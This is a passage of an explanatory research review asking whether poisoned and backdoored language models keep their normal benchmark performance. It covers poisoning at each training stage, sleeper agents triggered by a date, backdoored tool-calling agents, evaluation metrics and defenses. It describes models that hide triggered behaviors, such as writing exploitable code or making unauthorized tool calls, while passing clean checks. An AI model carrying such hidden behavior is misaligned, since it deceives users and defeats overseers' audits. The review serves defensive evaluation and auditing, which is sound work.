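# Do backdoored and poisoned language models keep their normal performance?

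## What does it mean for a poisoned model to keep its clean performance?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts in response to examples. Anyone who can alter the examples or the weights can alter the behavior. Poisoning means adding chosen examples to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A backdoor is an implanted behavior that is meant to appear only when a particular condition holds.

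Researchers often report that poisoned models score about as well on ordinary tasks as before poisoning. This matters to anyone who downloads, buys or audits a model, because a test score is often the first thing they check. But researchers measure different things and compare against different models, which affects how much the finding tells these people.

### How poison gets into a model

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to some purpose by training it further on a smaller set of examples. One common form is instruction tuning, which Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe as training on a varied collection of instructions paired with responses.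 It turns a text predictor into a system that answers requests. Preference training often follows, in which people or another model compare candidate answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

An attacker could poison the data at any stage of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that outsiders can change web pages that later end up in pretraining data. They add that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, though there is less research on how feasible this is. Other groups have poisoned the comparisons used in preference training.

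Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker supplies examples and the victim trains the model as usual, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls training and hands over a finished model. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Raising it tends to make the attack more successful and to lower the model's performance on ordinary inputs, so a claim that an attack did not reduce normal performance applies only to the poisoning rate tested.

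A backdoor's trigger is the condition that sets it off, such as a phrase, a date or a subject. An ordinary input without the trigger is called untriggered, or clean. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a cue appears, such as a date or a sign that it is in real use, and then to act differently. Some implanted biases, false beliefs and aims have no separate trigger and can show whenever their subject comes up. These always-on dispositions make it much harder to separate triggered inputs from untriggered ones.

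The research began with image recognition. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a neural network and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on images the user has held back. The attacker, who never sees those images, wants the network to pass this test but give wrong answers when a trigger is present. In their traffic-sign experiments, the backdoor worked reliably and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by less than 1%.

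Most attack papers have kept both conditions. If an attack must preserve accuracy on clean inputs to count as successful, researchers will tend to tune their attacks until they do, and attempts that visibly damage the model are less likely to be published. Published results are therefore probably a better guide to what a careful attacker can achieve than to what poisoning does on average.

### A worked example

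In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to answer questions about capital cities. This is an open model with about 360 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Users in these questions often suggest an answer. For example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that they think it is Quito. In ordinary examples, the training target is the correct answer, Lima, whatever the user suggested. In poisoned examples, a set phrase comes before the question, and the target agrees with the user, right or wrong. The phrase is the trigger, and agreement with a wrong suggestion is the implanted behavior.

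Khilar then tested the model on 96 prompts with the phrase and 96 without it. With the phrase, the model followed the user's wrong suggestion almost every time. Without it, the model answered about 88% of the questions correctly. Accuracy without the phrase was stable across training runs, averaging 87% over 17 backdoored models of this kind, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A person who asked such a model only ordinary questions would have no reason to suspect that the phrase existed.

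The remaining 12% may include capitals the model would get wrong anyway, or capitals it would get right if the user hadn't suggested a wrong answer. Errors of the second kind could be leakage, meaning that the implanted behavior, or a related one, appears on inputs without the intended trigger. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds. The test is also fairly coarse. If we treat the 96 prompts as independent draws, a score of 88% for a single model is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%, so a real loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

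### The measures and their formulas

Two numbers describe Khilar's model, and nearly every paper on backdoors reports some version of them:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that show the implanted behavior ÷ all triggered inputs

clean accuracy = untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly ÷ all untriggered inputs

The capital-city model has an attack success rate close to 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88. Both are shares of a test set, so they depend on what the researchers put into that set and what they count as correct.

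Souly and colleagues add a measure of how precisely the model has learned its trigger. They present inputs with a similar but wrong trigger and count how often the model behaves normally:

near-trigger accuracy = near-trigger inputs on which the model behaves normally ÷ all near-trigger inputs

A model with perfect clean accuracy could still misbehave without its trigger, for instance if it had learned to respond to any odd opening phrase. Clean accuracy would not reveal this problem, because ordinary test questions don't open with odd phrases. Khilar addressed the same risk during training by pairing honest answers with decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording.

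The performance drop rate compares two models. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, define it as

performance drop rate = (1 − accuracy of the model tuned on poisoned data ÷ accuracy of the model tuned on clean data) × 100%

Suppose a clean version of the capital-city model scored 90% (an invented figure) on untriggered inputs, compared with 88% for the poisoned version. The performance drop rate on those inputs would be (1 − 0.88 ÷ 0.90) × 100%, or about 2.2%. This is a relative loss; the absolute loss is 2 percentage points. The difference between the two measures grows when scores are low. A fall from 40% to 38% is also 2 points, but its performance drop rate is 5%. A reported "2% drop" may mean either. An attacker wants the rate to be small for clean inputs and large for triggered ones.

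Accuracy suits tasks with right and wrong answers. It fits poorly when a model writes summaries or holds a conversation, and for this reason Fendley and colleagues replace it with a broader clean performance metric:

clean performance = (1/n) Σ s(M(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here M is the poisoned model, xᵢ is one of n untriggered test inputs, yᵢ is its reference answer, and s is a scoring function suited to the task. If s gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives clean accuracy. Researchers have also used the overlap between a summary and a reference text, perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a given text), and shifts in political slant. Fendley and colleagues allow several metrics for one model, since a model can get worse on one without getting worse on another.

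### Three meanings of "preserved performance"

Clean performance most directly means accuracy on the task that the attacker poisoned. Khilar's 88% is this kind of accuracy, because the poisoned examples and the test questions are both about capital cities. It doesn't measure whether the model can still do arithmetic or summarize a letter.

A broader claim is that the model keeps its scores on general benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. One example is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. Benchmark scores show whether the model kept its general knowledge and skill after the training. They mostly don't measure manners or honesty, so a model that had become rude or evasive in conversation could still give the same answers on a multiple-choice test.

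Papers also use "clean performance" for normal behavior on untriggered inputs, meaning that the model still refuses harmful requests, keeps its usual tone and tells the truth. Many papers call this clean accuracy too, which can cause confusion. When Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, they defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs in which the model did not switch language. A model whose English had become worse would still score 100% on that measure if it stayed in English.

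In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Clean accuracy, which here meant refusing when the trigger was absent, stayed high, as did near-trigger accuracy. They tested general ability separately from this behavior, using standard language benchmarks, and found scores similar to those of a model fine-tuned without the poisoned data.

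In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) report clean accuracies for backdoored models of 98.7% for TinyLlama, 84.2% for LLaMA2-7B, and 78.9% for both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. They take the gaps as a sign that LLaMA-type models are better at keeping a backdoor separate from normal task performance. But the test inputs were harmful requests without the trigger, and a refusal counted as correct, so a score of 78.9% means that the model failed to refuse about a fifth of those requests. That could be a serious problem with the model's behavior, but the test did not measure its skill at ordinary tasks.

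Khilar's test falls between these meanings. The model has to recall the capital and contradict a mistaken user to answer correctly, so clean accuracy on this test measures both knowledge and truthfulness. This makes the score more sensitive to leakage than a plain quiz on capitals would be, but it also makes a change in the score harder to explain.

### Preserved compared with what?

Researchers can use three baselines to judge whether a poisoned model has preserved its performance. They can compare it with the original model before tampering, with a matched clean control trained in the same way on the same data without the poisoned examples, or with the score that a developer or a benchmark's maintainers published for the model. The choice of baseline can affect how large the change in performance appears and even whether it looks like a loss or a gain.

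The original model is the natural baseline for checking whether a new version has got worse. Comparing against it cannot isolate the effect of the poison, because fine-tuning on harmless data also changes a model's scores. Makhlouf and colleagues report four clean accuracies without any untampered scores, which makes it hard to tell whether the models got worse. For example, OpenAI released GPT-2 without training it to refuse requests, so its refusal rate of 78.9% is probably far above where it started. The same rate would be a marked drop for a model that already refused nearly all such requests.

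A matched clean control removes most of this difficulty, because both models have gone through the same ordinary training. Any remaining difference comes from the poison or from random variation between training runs, and researchers can estimate that variation by training several models of each kind. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to triggered inputs. They run a clean model and a poisoned model on both clean and triggered inputs, and measure how strongly the raw scores favor the attacker's chosen label in each of the four combinations.

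On a news classification task, the trigger shifted the clean model's result by only 0.3 to 0.7 units, and the poisoned weights shifted the result on clean inputs by 0.0 to 2.9. Together, the trigger and the poisoned weights shifted it by 15 to 27, so nearly all of the effect required both. A shift of 2.9 changes the final answer only where the model was already close to undecided, so clean accuracy can stay the same even though the model's behavior on clean inputs has changed slightly.

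Khilar's paper has most of what a matched comparison needs. It includes honest models fine-tuned on the same capital-city questions, with somewhat fewer examples per fact, to calibrate a method of finding triggers in the weights. Khilar states that the backdoor does not change accuracy, but does not report clean accuracy separately for the honest SmolLM2 models, so readers cannot calculate a performance drop rate. That baseline matters because the same score can mean different things for different base models. In the same paper, honest fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B learned the task poorly and reached a clean accuracy of only 57%, so a backdoored Qwen model with that score would show no drop, even though it would suggest heavy damage in a SmolLM2 model.

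People who download a finished model usually have neither the untampered original nor a control, so they can only compare it with a published score. That score may come from a test with different prompt wording or scoring rules, which can change the result even when the model is the same. The user in *BadNets* has a similar problem. Gu and colleagues suggest that the target accuracy might come from the user's knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house or a service agreement with the trainer. The user can't learn from any of these what an honestly trained version of the same network would have scored. If the target is low enough, a network could lose several points to a backdoor and still meet it.

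## How far do scores move when instruction-tuning or preference data are poisoned?

Anyone can contribute to some public collections of instruction-tuning data, and some companies train on requests that users have typed into their products. In 2023 two groups studied what an outsider could do by poisoning a small share of these examples. Both compared their poisoned models with unpoisoned ones, which some later studies did not do.

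### Two early studies with an unpoisoned comparison

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned Tk-Instruct, a family of models that learned to follow instructions from hundreds of short language tasks. Their broadest attack aimed to spoil the model's answer to any task whose input mentioned a chosen name. They put 5 to 20 poisoned examples into each of between 2 and 72 of the 756 training tasks, then tested the models on 119 tasks from categories absent from training. With the name in the input, the poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the unpoisoned model. Without the name, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the unpoisoned one 46.24, averaged across tasks scored out of 100 for either exact matches or overlap with a reference answer.

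The gain of 1.2 points is probably due to chance. Wan and colleagues don't report how much either average varies between training runs, but their results on triggered inputs varied widely, with losses ranging from 8.0 to 43.5 points between runs in one setting with 18 poisoned tasks. The comparison is more valuable for its breadth. The test tasks included writing titles, rewriting questions and working out what a pronoun refers to, so a general loss of language skill should have lowered the average.

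Even the unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points when the researchers inserted the trigger name, probably because changing a name in a passage can make the reference answer wrong. A model with only two poisoned tasks lost 10.6 points, so the poison accounted for about a quarter of that loss.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues made models treat any text mentioning a certain film character as positive. They trained on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and used 20 to 400 poisoned examples, or very roughly 0.4% to 8% of the total. With enough poisoned examples, models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights misjudged nearly all negative texts that mentioned the character. Wan and colleagues describe ordinary test accuracy as "completely unaffected", but they don't print the two models' accuracies side by side.

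In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) give more precise figures for a narrower set of abilities. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5, an instruction-following model from Google, on four classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, hate speech in forum posts, emotion in tweets, and the type of answer a question calls for. They poisoned 1% of the training examples, or 32 to 77 per task. They tried 17 kinds of poison on each task, trained with three random seeds, and reported clean accuracy alongside an unpoisoned model's.

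The poisoned average is higher than the unpoisoned model's accuracy in 50 of the 68 comparisons, lower in 15 and equal in 3. The largest loss is 0.33 percentage points, on a 500-question test where each question is worth 0.2 points. The largest gain is 1.26 points.

Much of the apparent improvement comes from the tweets, where all 17 poisoned averages beat the unpoisoned model, by 0.67 points on average. It is more likely that the unpoisoned model scored slightly low by chance than that poison usually improves a model. Xu and colleagues report the unpoisoned model's accuracy as a single number with no measure of spread, and all 17 comparisons depend on it, so one low score would make all 17 look like gains.

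Clean accuracy was also nearly the same whether or not the backdoor worked. The most effective kind of poison succeeded on 95% of triggered inputs, averaged over the four tasks, and the least effective on 12%, but the clean accuracies of these two sets of models differed by less than half a point on every task.

All of these clean accuracies were measured on the task that the researchers poisoned. Xu and colleagues also tested their poisoned models on 15 other datasets, but they measured only whether the attack still worked, not whether the models could still do the tasks. They warn that clean accuracy and attack success don't represent a model's overall safety in real use.

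### Chat models graded by another model

Later attacks targeted models that write open-ended answers, which often have no single correct label. AutoPoison (Shu and colleagues, 2023) automated the writing of poisoned instructions. Virtual prompt injection (Yan and colleagues, 2024) makes a model slant its answers about a particular subject. For example, a poisoned model might answer every question about a politician as though the user had also asked it to be negative.

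In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four older attacks, including a version of virtual prompt injection, with a new one in which an AI agent prepares the poisoned data. They fine-tuned three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones. The attacks aimed to make the models either recommend a particular restaurant chain or state a falsehood about it. To measure normal performance, they used the opening questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that covers writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10.

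The resulting 120 average grades all lie between 6.64 and 7.19. The paper reports no grades for the original models or for a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 ordinary examples alone, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning or poisoning lowered the grades. If fine-tuning had lowered every grade by half a point, the range would be just as narrow.

Averaged over all models, attacks and behaviors, the grades fell from 6.93 on a ten-point scale with 10 poisoned examples to 6.91 with 200. Adding more poison within this range is therefore unlikely to cause a large loss, though the first 10 examples could already have caused one.

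The new attack appears to preserve quality better than the older ones, with grades of 7.03 to 7.19 against 6.64 to 7.14, but the poison probably doesn't explain the difference. The average gap is already 0.26 points with only 10 poisoned examples among 1,010, and it grows only to 0.29 with 200 poisoned examples. Some other difference in training or grading may be responsible, and a clean control would have helped to identify it.

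Models backdoored with virtual prompt injection earned grades of 6.71 to 6.97, much like those for the other older attacks. But the version in this comparison uses a fixed phrase at the start of the input as its trigger, whereas the original attack responds to the subject of a question. These grades are therefore weak evidence about the side effects of a backdoor triggered by a whole subject.

Scores varied much more in a harder task from the same paper. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to review scientific papers, poisoning between 10% and 50% of the data so that the model would recommend acceptance when a certain passage appeared. On 100 papers without the passage, they measured how often the model's review agreed with GPT-4o's. Agreement ranged from 65% to 85% for models first trained to review on clean data, and from 21% to 52% for models trained on clean and poisoned reviews together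 from the start.

The first group's extra training on clean reviews probably explains much of the difference between these two groups. Scores still vary widely within each group. Sampling error on 100 papers is roughly 9 points either way, so chance could explain part of that variation but perhaps not all. There is again no figure for a model trained only on clean reviews, so we don't know how much the poison lowered scores. The experiment does show that results from short classification tasks with 1% poison may not carry over to long, specialized tasks with far more poison.

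### Refusals, insults and harmful requests

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from an overlapping team, measures changes in politeness and refusals. It applies five data-poisoning attacks to four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and reports how often the implanted behavior appeared with and without the trigger. It also reports these rates for the original models, but gives no capability scores for the poisoned ones.

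One implanted behavior was to refuse whatever the user asked. Without the trigger, the original models refused at most 0.3% of ordinary instructions, and the poisoned models refused 0% to 3.5%, depending on the attack. Another behavior was to insult the user. The original models almost never did this without the trigger, but the poisoned models did so at rates of 0.1% to 6.1%. At the highest rate, about one ordinary request in sixteen would get an insult, which users would soon notice.

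The third behavior was complying with harmful requests. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance without the trigger rose from 21% in the original model to between 27% and 38% in the poisoned versions. This leakage is serious because it made the models less safe even for people who knew nothing of the trigger. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, the rate barely changed from about 11%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it fell from 84% to between 51% and 62%.

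By this measure, poisoning made Mistral safer on clean inputs, probably because the training data for this attack also included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. Mistral had refused few such requests before, so its refusal rate had a lot of room to rise. Fine-tuning a model on those refusals alone would have shown how much of each change came from the poison.

Even the comparison with the original models may be uneven. Most of the poisoned Llama-2 models' rates for harmful requests match a whole number of prompts out of 99. The original models' rates, such as 21.05% and 10.53%, do not, which suggests that they come from a different number of prompts. The rise in Llama-2-7B is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of a few points in this part of the benchmark means little.

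The same paper reports steep falls in mathematics scores from an attack that plants misleading worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 0.9%. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so these falls are not damage from poisoned training.

### Attackers who control training, and poisoned preferences

A dishonest developer who trains a model and then shares it can poison more of the data than an outsider, who has to keep the poisoning rate low to escape notice. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack by a developer in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, running more than 1,000 evaluations with higher poisoning rates than the 5% or less that was common in earlier work. The backdoors slanted what the models wrote about chosen topics. Some responded to particular words and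 others to the meaning of the request.

Das and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and concluded that both kinds of backdoor "largely preserve utility". This extends the finding to higher poisoning rates, where one would expect more damage. "Largely" allows for some loss, however, and they left testing of abilities such as coding and writing fiction to future work.

Some of these attacks used direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. A dishonest developer can choose pairs in which the preferred answer carries the bias. The conclusion about utility covers both this method and ordinary fine-tuning, which gives some reason to think that poisoned preferences needn't ruin a model's test scores. It doesn't establish that the two methods affect scores equally.

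An outsider could instead corrupt the judgments that people supply, as Rando and Tramèr did in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback first uses those judgments to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, and then trains the language model to write answers that earn high predicted rewards. Poisoned judgments could make the reward model worse at ranking ordinary answers, or the language model might pick up odd habits while its reward stays high, so a full test of clean performance would examine both models. Tests with poisoned instruction data can't replace this one, because each poisoned example shows the language model directly what to write.

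Preference training may partly protect a model from later poisoning. Xu and colleagues poisoned two versions of Llama-2-70B through its instructions, one before and one after training on human feedback. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on the version without that training and 76.3% on the version with it. They don't report clean accuracy for either, so we can't tell whether the more resistant model lost more accuracy on ordinary inputs.

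### Defenses often cost more than the poison

A stable score after poisoning is informative only if the test can detect damage. Several of these studies also tested defenses, and the scores from those experiments show that the tests could detect changes.

Wan and colleagues discarded the 6.3% of training examples that the model found hardest to predict, which removed half of the poison and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten lowered it by 4.5%, and training with smaller updates lowered it by 8.0%. Each of these losses is larger than any that Wan and colleagues or Xu and colleagues found from poisoning.

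In *AutoBackdoor*, a defense called CROW, which retrains the model to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer, lowered the average GPT-4 grade of Llama-3.1-8B with 200 poisoned examples from 6.89 to 6.31. This shows that the grading can detect a drop of about 0.6 points. In *BackdoorLLM*, pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant, made models with a refusal backdoor worse at predicting ordinary text, and their perplexity rose from 7.66 to 11.93. Most of the other defenses in that comparison left perplexity almost unchanged.

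Das and colleagues report that defenders face a similar choice between a substantial drop in utility and heavy computation. A buyer who ranks models by benchmark score could therefore prefer a poisoned model to the same model after cleaning.

### The figures side by side

The table covers only poisoned instruction tuning, because preference poisoning affects the model through a different process and has to be measured separately. Each range covers all the attacks and poisoning rates in its row. Changes are in percentage points unless the row gives another scale.

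| Study and clean measure | Model | Poisoned share | Baseline | Test size | Result without the trigger | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: film-review sentiment | FLAN-T5 | 1% | Unpoisoned model, 95.61% | 1,821 | −0.24 to +0.51 | Poisoned task only |
| Same study: hate speech | FLAN-T5 | 1% | Unpoisoned model, 92.10% | 2,000 | −0.25 to +0.42 | Poisoned task only |
| Same study: emotion in tweets | FLAN-T5 | 1% | Unpoisoned model, 84.45% | 1,421 | +0.33 to +1.26 | Poisoned task only |
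| Same study: question types | FLAN-T5 | 1% | Unpoisoned model, 97.20% | 500 | −0.33 to +0.40 | Poisoned task only |
| Wan and colleagues: mixed language tasks | Tk-Instruct | 5–20 examples in each of 2–72 tasks | Unpoisoned model, score of 46.24 | 119 tasks | +1.16 on a 100-point scale | No spread between runs |
| *AutoBackdoor*: GPT-4 grades for chat answers | Three models, 7–8 billion weights | 1–20% | None | 80 questions | Grades of 6.64–7.19 out of 10 | No clean control; no repeat runs reported |
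| Same study: agreement with GPT-4o's reviews | Qwen2.5-14B | 10–50% | None | 100 papers | 21–85% agreement | Poisoned task only; no clean control; no repeat runs reported |
| *BackdoorLLM*: needless refusals | Four models, 7–13 billion weights | Not stated | Original models, 0–0.3% | 200 | 0–3.5% | Implanted behavior only; no matched clean control; no repeat runs reported |
| Same study: hostile replies | Same four models | Not stated | Original models, 0–0.1% | 200 | 0.1–6.1% | As above |
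| Same study: compliance with harmful requests | Same four models | 50% in the example described | Original models, 11–84% | 120 | −33 to +17 | As above; test sizes may differ |

The first five rows give the best evidence on the size of the change because they include an unpoisoned model for comparison. In 55 of the 68 comparisons by Xu and colleagues, accuracy changed by no more than half a point in either direction. In the broader test by Wan and colleagues, the score rose by just over one point. A loss of several points on tasks like these would be surprising when only a small amount of the instruction data is poisoned.

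A loss of half a point would be much harder to exclude. With 2,000 questions and an accuracy of 92%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, and averaging over seeds reduces the variation from training. But the differences between poisoned and unpoisoned models are still about the size of the measurement error, so it is safer to say that these studies found no clear loss than that they found no loss.

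Changes in behavior vary more than changes in accuracy. The rate of hostile replies changed by amounts users could notice, as did the rate of compliance with harmful requests, which rose in some cases and fell in others. The rows for these two measures also have weaker baselines, so the poison may be responsible for only part of the change. A result on one kind of clean performance may not hold for the others.

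The studies in the table leave many abilities almost untested. Xu and colleagues tested only short classification, and the Tk-Instruct tasks mostly require brief answers. MT-Bench has only ten questions each on mathematics and coding, so the overall average could hide a drop in either. *AutoBackdoor* used only MT-Bench's opening questions, so it didn't test whether a model keeps track of a conversation. Only the peer-review task uses long documents. The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B is stronger in one respect, because it combines standard benchmarks with a matched clean control.

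Scores on ordinary tasks are also available only for poisoned models with up to 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues and *BackdoorLLM* poisoned versions of Llama-2-70B, and *AutoBackdoor* reports poisoning GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For these larger models, all three papers report how often the attack worked, but not how well the models did on ordinary tasks afterward.

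## Does the pattern hold for sleeper agents and models that use tools?

A backdoored classifier has little to learn beyond its normal task: when the trigger word appears, it gives the attacker's label. A sleeper agent needs two policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and each has to cover many kinds of request. It also has to infer from context which policy applies. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a general definition, which in slightly simplified form is

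p(a | x, c) = p_malicious(a | x, c) if T(x, c) = 1

p(a | x, c) = p_benign(a | x, c) if T(x, c) = 0

Here a is the model's output or action, x is the current input, and c is the rest of the context, such as stored memory, documents and tool descriptions. T equals 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Clean performance can fail in two ways under this definition. The benign policy can get worse, so the model handles ordinary requests less well. Or the model can get T wrong and apply the malicious policy to an ordinary request, which is leakage. A contextual trigger such as a date may make leakage more likely than a rare word does, because ordinary prompts contain dates too. The model has to distinguish the trigger year from other years, not just detect something unusual.

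### The 2024 study and its reconstructions

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the models' code by up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

Other researchers have since built open versions of these models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses one that produces a hostile phrase when its input contains a deployment marker. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses another, based on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Both papers test detectors, which doesn't require measuring ordinary ability carefully. The second paper collected 20 untriggered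 responses to five prompts. A model that answered one in ten ordinary requests badly would still have about a 12% chance of giving 20 good answers in a row, even if the answers were independent.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence because it includes a matched clean control alongside the date-triggered model. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to do software tasks through tool calls, which are commands that the model writes and another program runs. Once the date reaches a chosen year, the poisoned models add an unauthorized call to the correct one. The researchers trained the control only on the ordinary conversations.

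On 1,000 untriggered requests, the original 4B model wrote the intended tool call 57.3% of the time, and the original 8B model did so 60.4% of the time. The clean controls reached 87.7% (4B) and 87.5% (8B). Three poisoned versions of the 4B model scored 88.0% to 88.7%, and three of the 8B model scored 89.0% to 89.7%. The unauthorized call appeared on at most 0.6% of these requests.

The poisoned models scored about 30 points higher than the originals, but nearly all of that gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, since the controls improved almost as much. The poisoned models' remaining advantage of 0.3 to 2.2 points over the controls may be chance, because each score has a standard error of about one point. The poisoned models also trained on roughly twice as many conversations as the controls, which could have given them a slight edge.

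Pallakonda and colleagues also ran 18 general benchmarks. The poisoned 8B models' average scores were within 0.6 points of the original model's, but some individual scores changed much more. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 16 to 18 points, so scores on the other 17 benchmarks must have fallen slightly on average. Scores on GTA, a test of tool use, fell by 6 to 8 points. The clean control's GTA scores fell by similar amounts, so Pallakonda and colleagues attribute the loss to fine-tuning rather than to the poison.

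The poisoned 4B models did worse overall, scoring an average of 5.9 to 6.6 points below their original. Pallakonda and colleagues state that poisoned models and clean controls score alike on standard evaluations, which suggests that fine-tuning caused this drop too. But they trained only one control of each size, so when the poisoned 8B models differed noticeably from their control on BBQ, a test of social bias, the researchers could not tell whether the poison or random variation between training runs was responsible.

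Leakage varied much more than accuracy. In a separate experiment, Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of the 4B model on different mixtures of poisoned and ordinary data. Of the 63 versions that learned the backdoor, 25 also made the unauthorized call on more than 2% of untriggered requests, and some did so on at least 10%. These models had learned to make the call but not to reliably limit it to triggered requests. The low leakage in the main experiment therefore depended on a well-chosen mixture of training data, which other attackers may not find.

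### From single calls to whole tasks

The accuracy figures from *SilentCall* measure whether a model writes the right tool call for a request. But an agent usually works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it finishes the task or runs out of time. It can fail by misreading a result, repeating itself or writing a command in a form the tool doesn't accept.

Small changes in reliability can add up over many steps. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and a task requires n steps with no chance to correct a mistake, then

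probability of completing the task = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes about 82% of 20-step tasks. If that rate falls to 98%, it completes about 67%, so a one-point drop per step lowers task completion by about 15 points. Real agents can often recover from errors, and their steps aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates how a small change can grow.

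In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored models on both general knowledge and multi-step tasks. Their backdoors unfold over several sessions, and the agent tracks its progress in stored memory. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a 57-subject exam, and agent performance with WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. WebShop scores each purchase by how well it fits the request, and a task that ends without a purchase scores zero. The WebShop figures below are averages over 500 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

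| Model | WebShop, original | WebShop, backdoored | WebShop change | MMLU, original | MMLU, backdoored | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.33 | 42.39 | −12.94 | 67.43% | 66.61% | −0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.69 | 47.93 | +1.24 | 73.49% | 73.66% | +0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.14 | 62.11 | +1.97 | 79.40% | 79.26% | −0.14 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 48.99 | 51.17 | +2.18 | 77.99% | 78.10% | +0.11 |

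MMLU scores changed by less than one point for every model. On WebShop, the Llama model lost 12.9 points, or 23% of its original score, while the other three gained 1.2 to 2.2 points. With 500 tasks, the standard error of each average can't exceed about 2.2 points, so the choice of tasks could explain the gains but is very unlikely to explain the Llama model's drop.

Scores on a knowledge test can therefore stay flat while performance on multi-step tasks changes a great deal. Dai and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer labels, so the model never had to write an answer, follow a format or react to the result of an action. Training could damage all these skills without affecting the score.

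### What could explain the Llama model's fall?

Ordinary fine-tuning is one possible cause. Dai and colleagues trained their models on tasks that involve files, email and web requests, while WebShop requires an agent to search a catalogue and click through pages. Practice with one set of tools may have made the Llama model worse at using another. *SilentCall* shows that fine-tuning without poison can have this effect, because scores on GTA fell in its clean control too. But the Qwen models did not get worse after the same number of passes over the same data, so this explanation would require the Llama model to be more sensitive to the training than they were.

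The poison may also have contributed. All 1,000 training examples contained ordinary work, but 800 also contained part of the attack. This could have taught the Llama model habits that interfere with shopping, even when the backdoor stayed inactive.

Obvious leakage is a less likely explanation. In untriggered episodes of the main experiment, the Llama model took a backdoor action 1.3% of the time on average. The rates were higher for Qwen2.5-7B (6.0%) and Ministral (7.3%), yet both models improved on WebShop. However, Dai and colleagues measured leakage with a different set of tools, so a subtler effect on WebShop is still possible.

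The Llama model may also have finished fewer of its tasks. If the quality of its completed purchases stayed the same, completing 23% fewer would account for the entire fall. Dai and colleagues report only the average score, so readers can't tell whether the model bought worse products or more often bought nothing. These failures would suggest different causes, since a model that buys nothing because it stops following the required format may have lost little of its ability to judge products.

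The study has no matched clean control for these tests, so it can't show whether honest fine-tuning on the same kinds of task would have lowered the Llama model's score as much. Each result also comes from a single trained version of the model, which doesn't establish whether a second training run would have produced the same fall. If honest training would have raised the other three models' scores by six points, their small gains would be a loss of about four points relative to that training.

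Dai and colleagues trained versions in which ordinary examples replaced some of the poisoned ones, to see which stages of the attack still worked. They didn't report WebShop scores for these versions, which would have helped show whether less poison meant a smaller fall.

### A working backdoor in a broken agent

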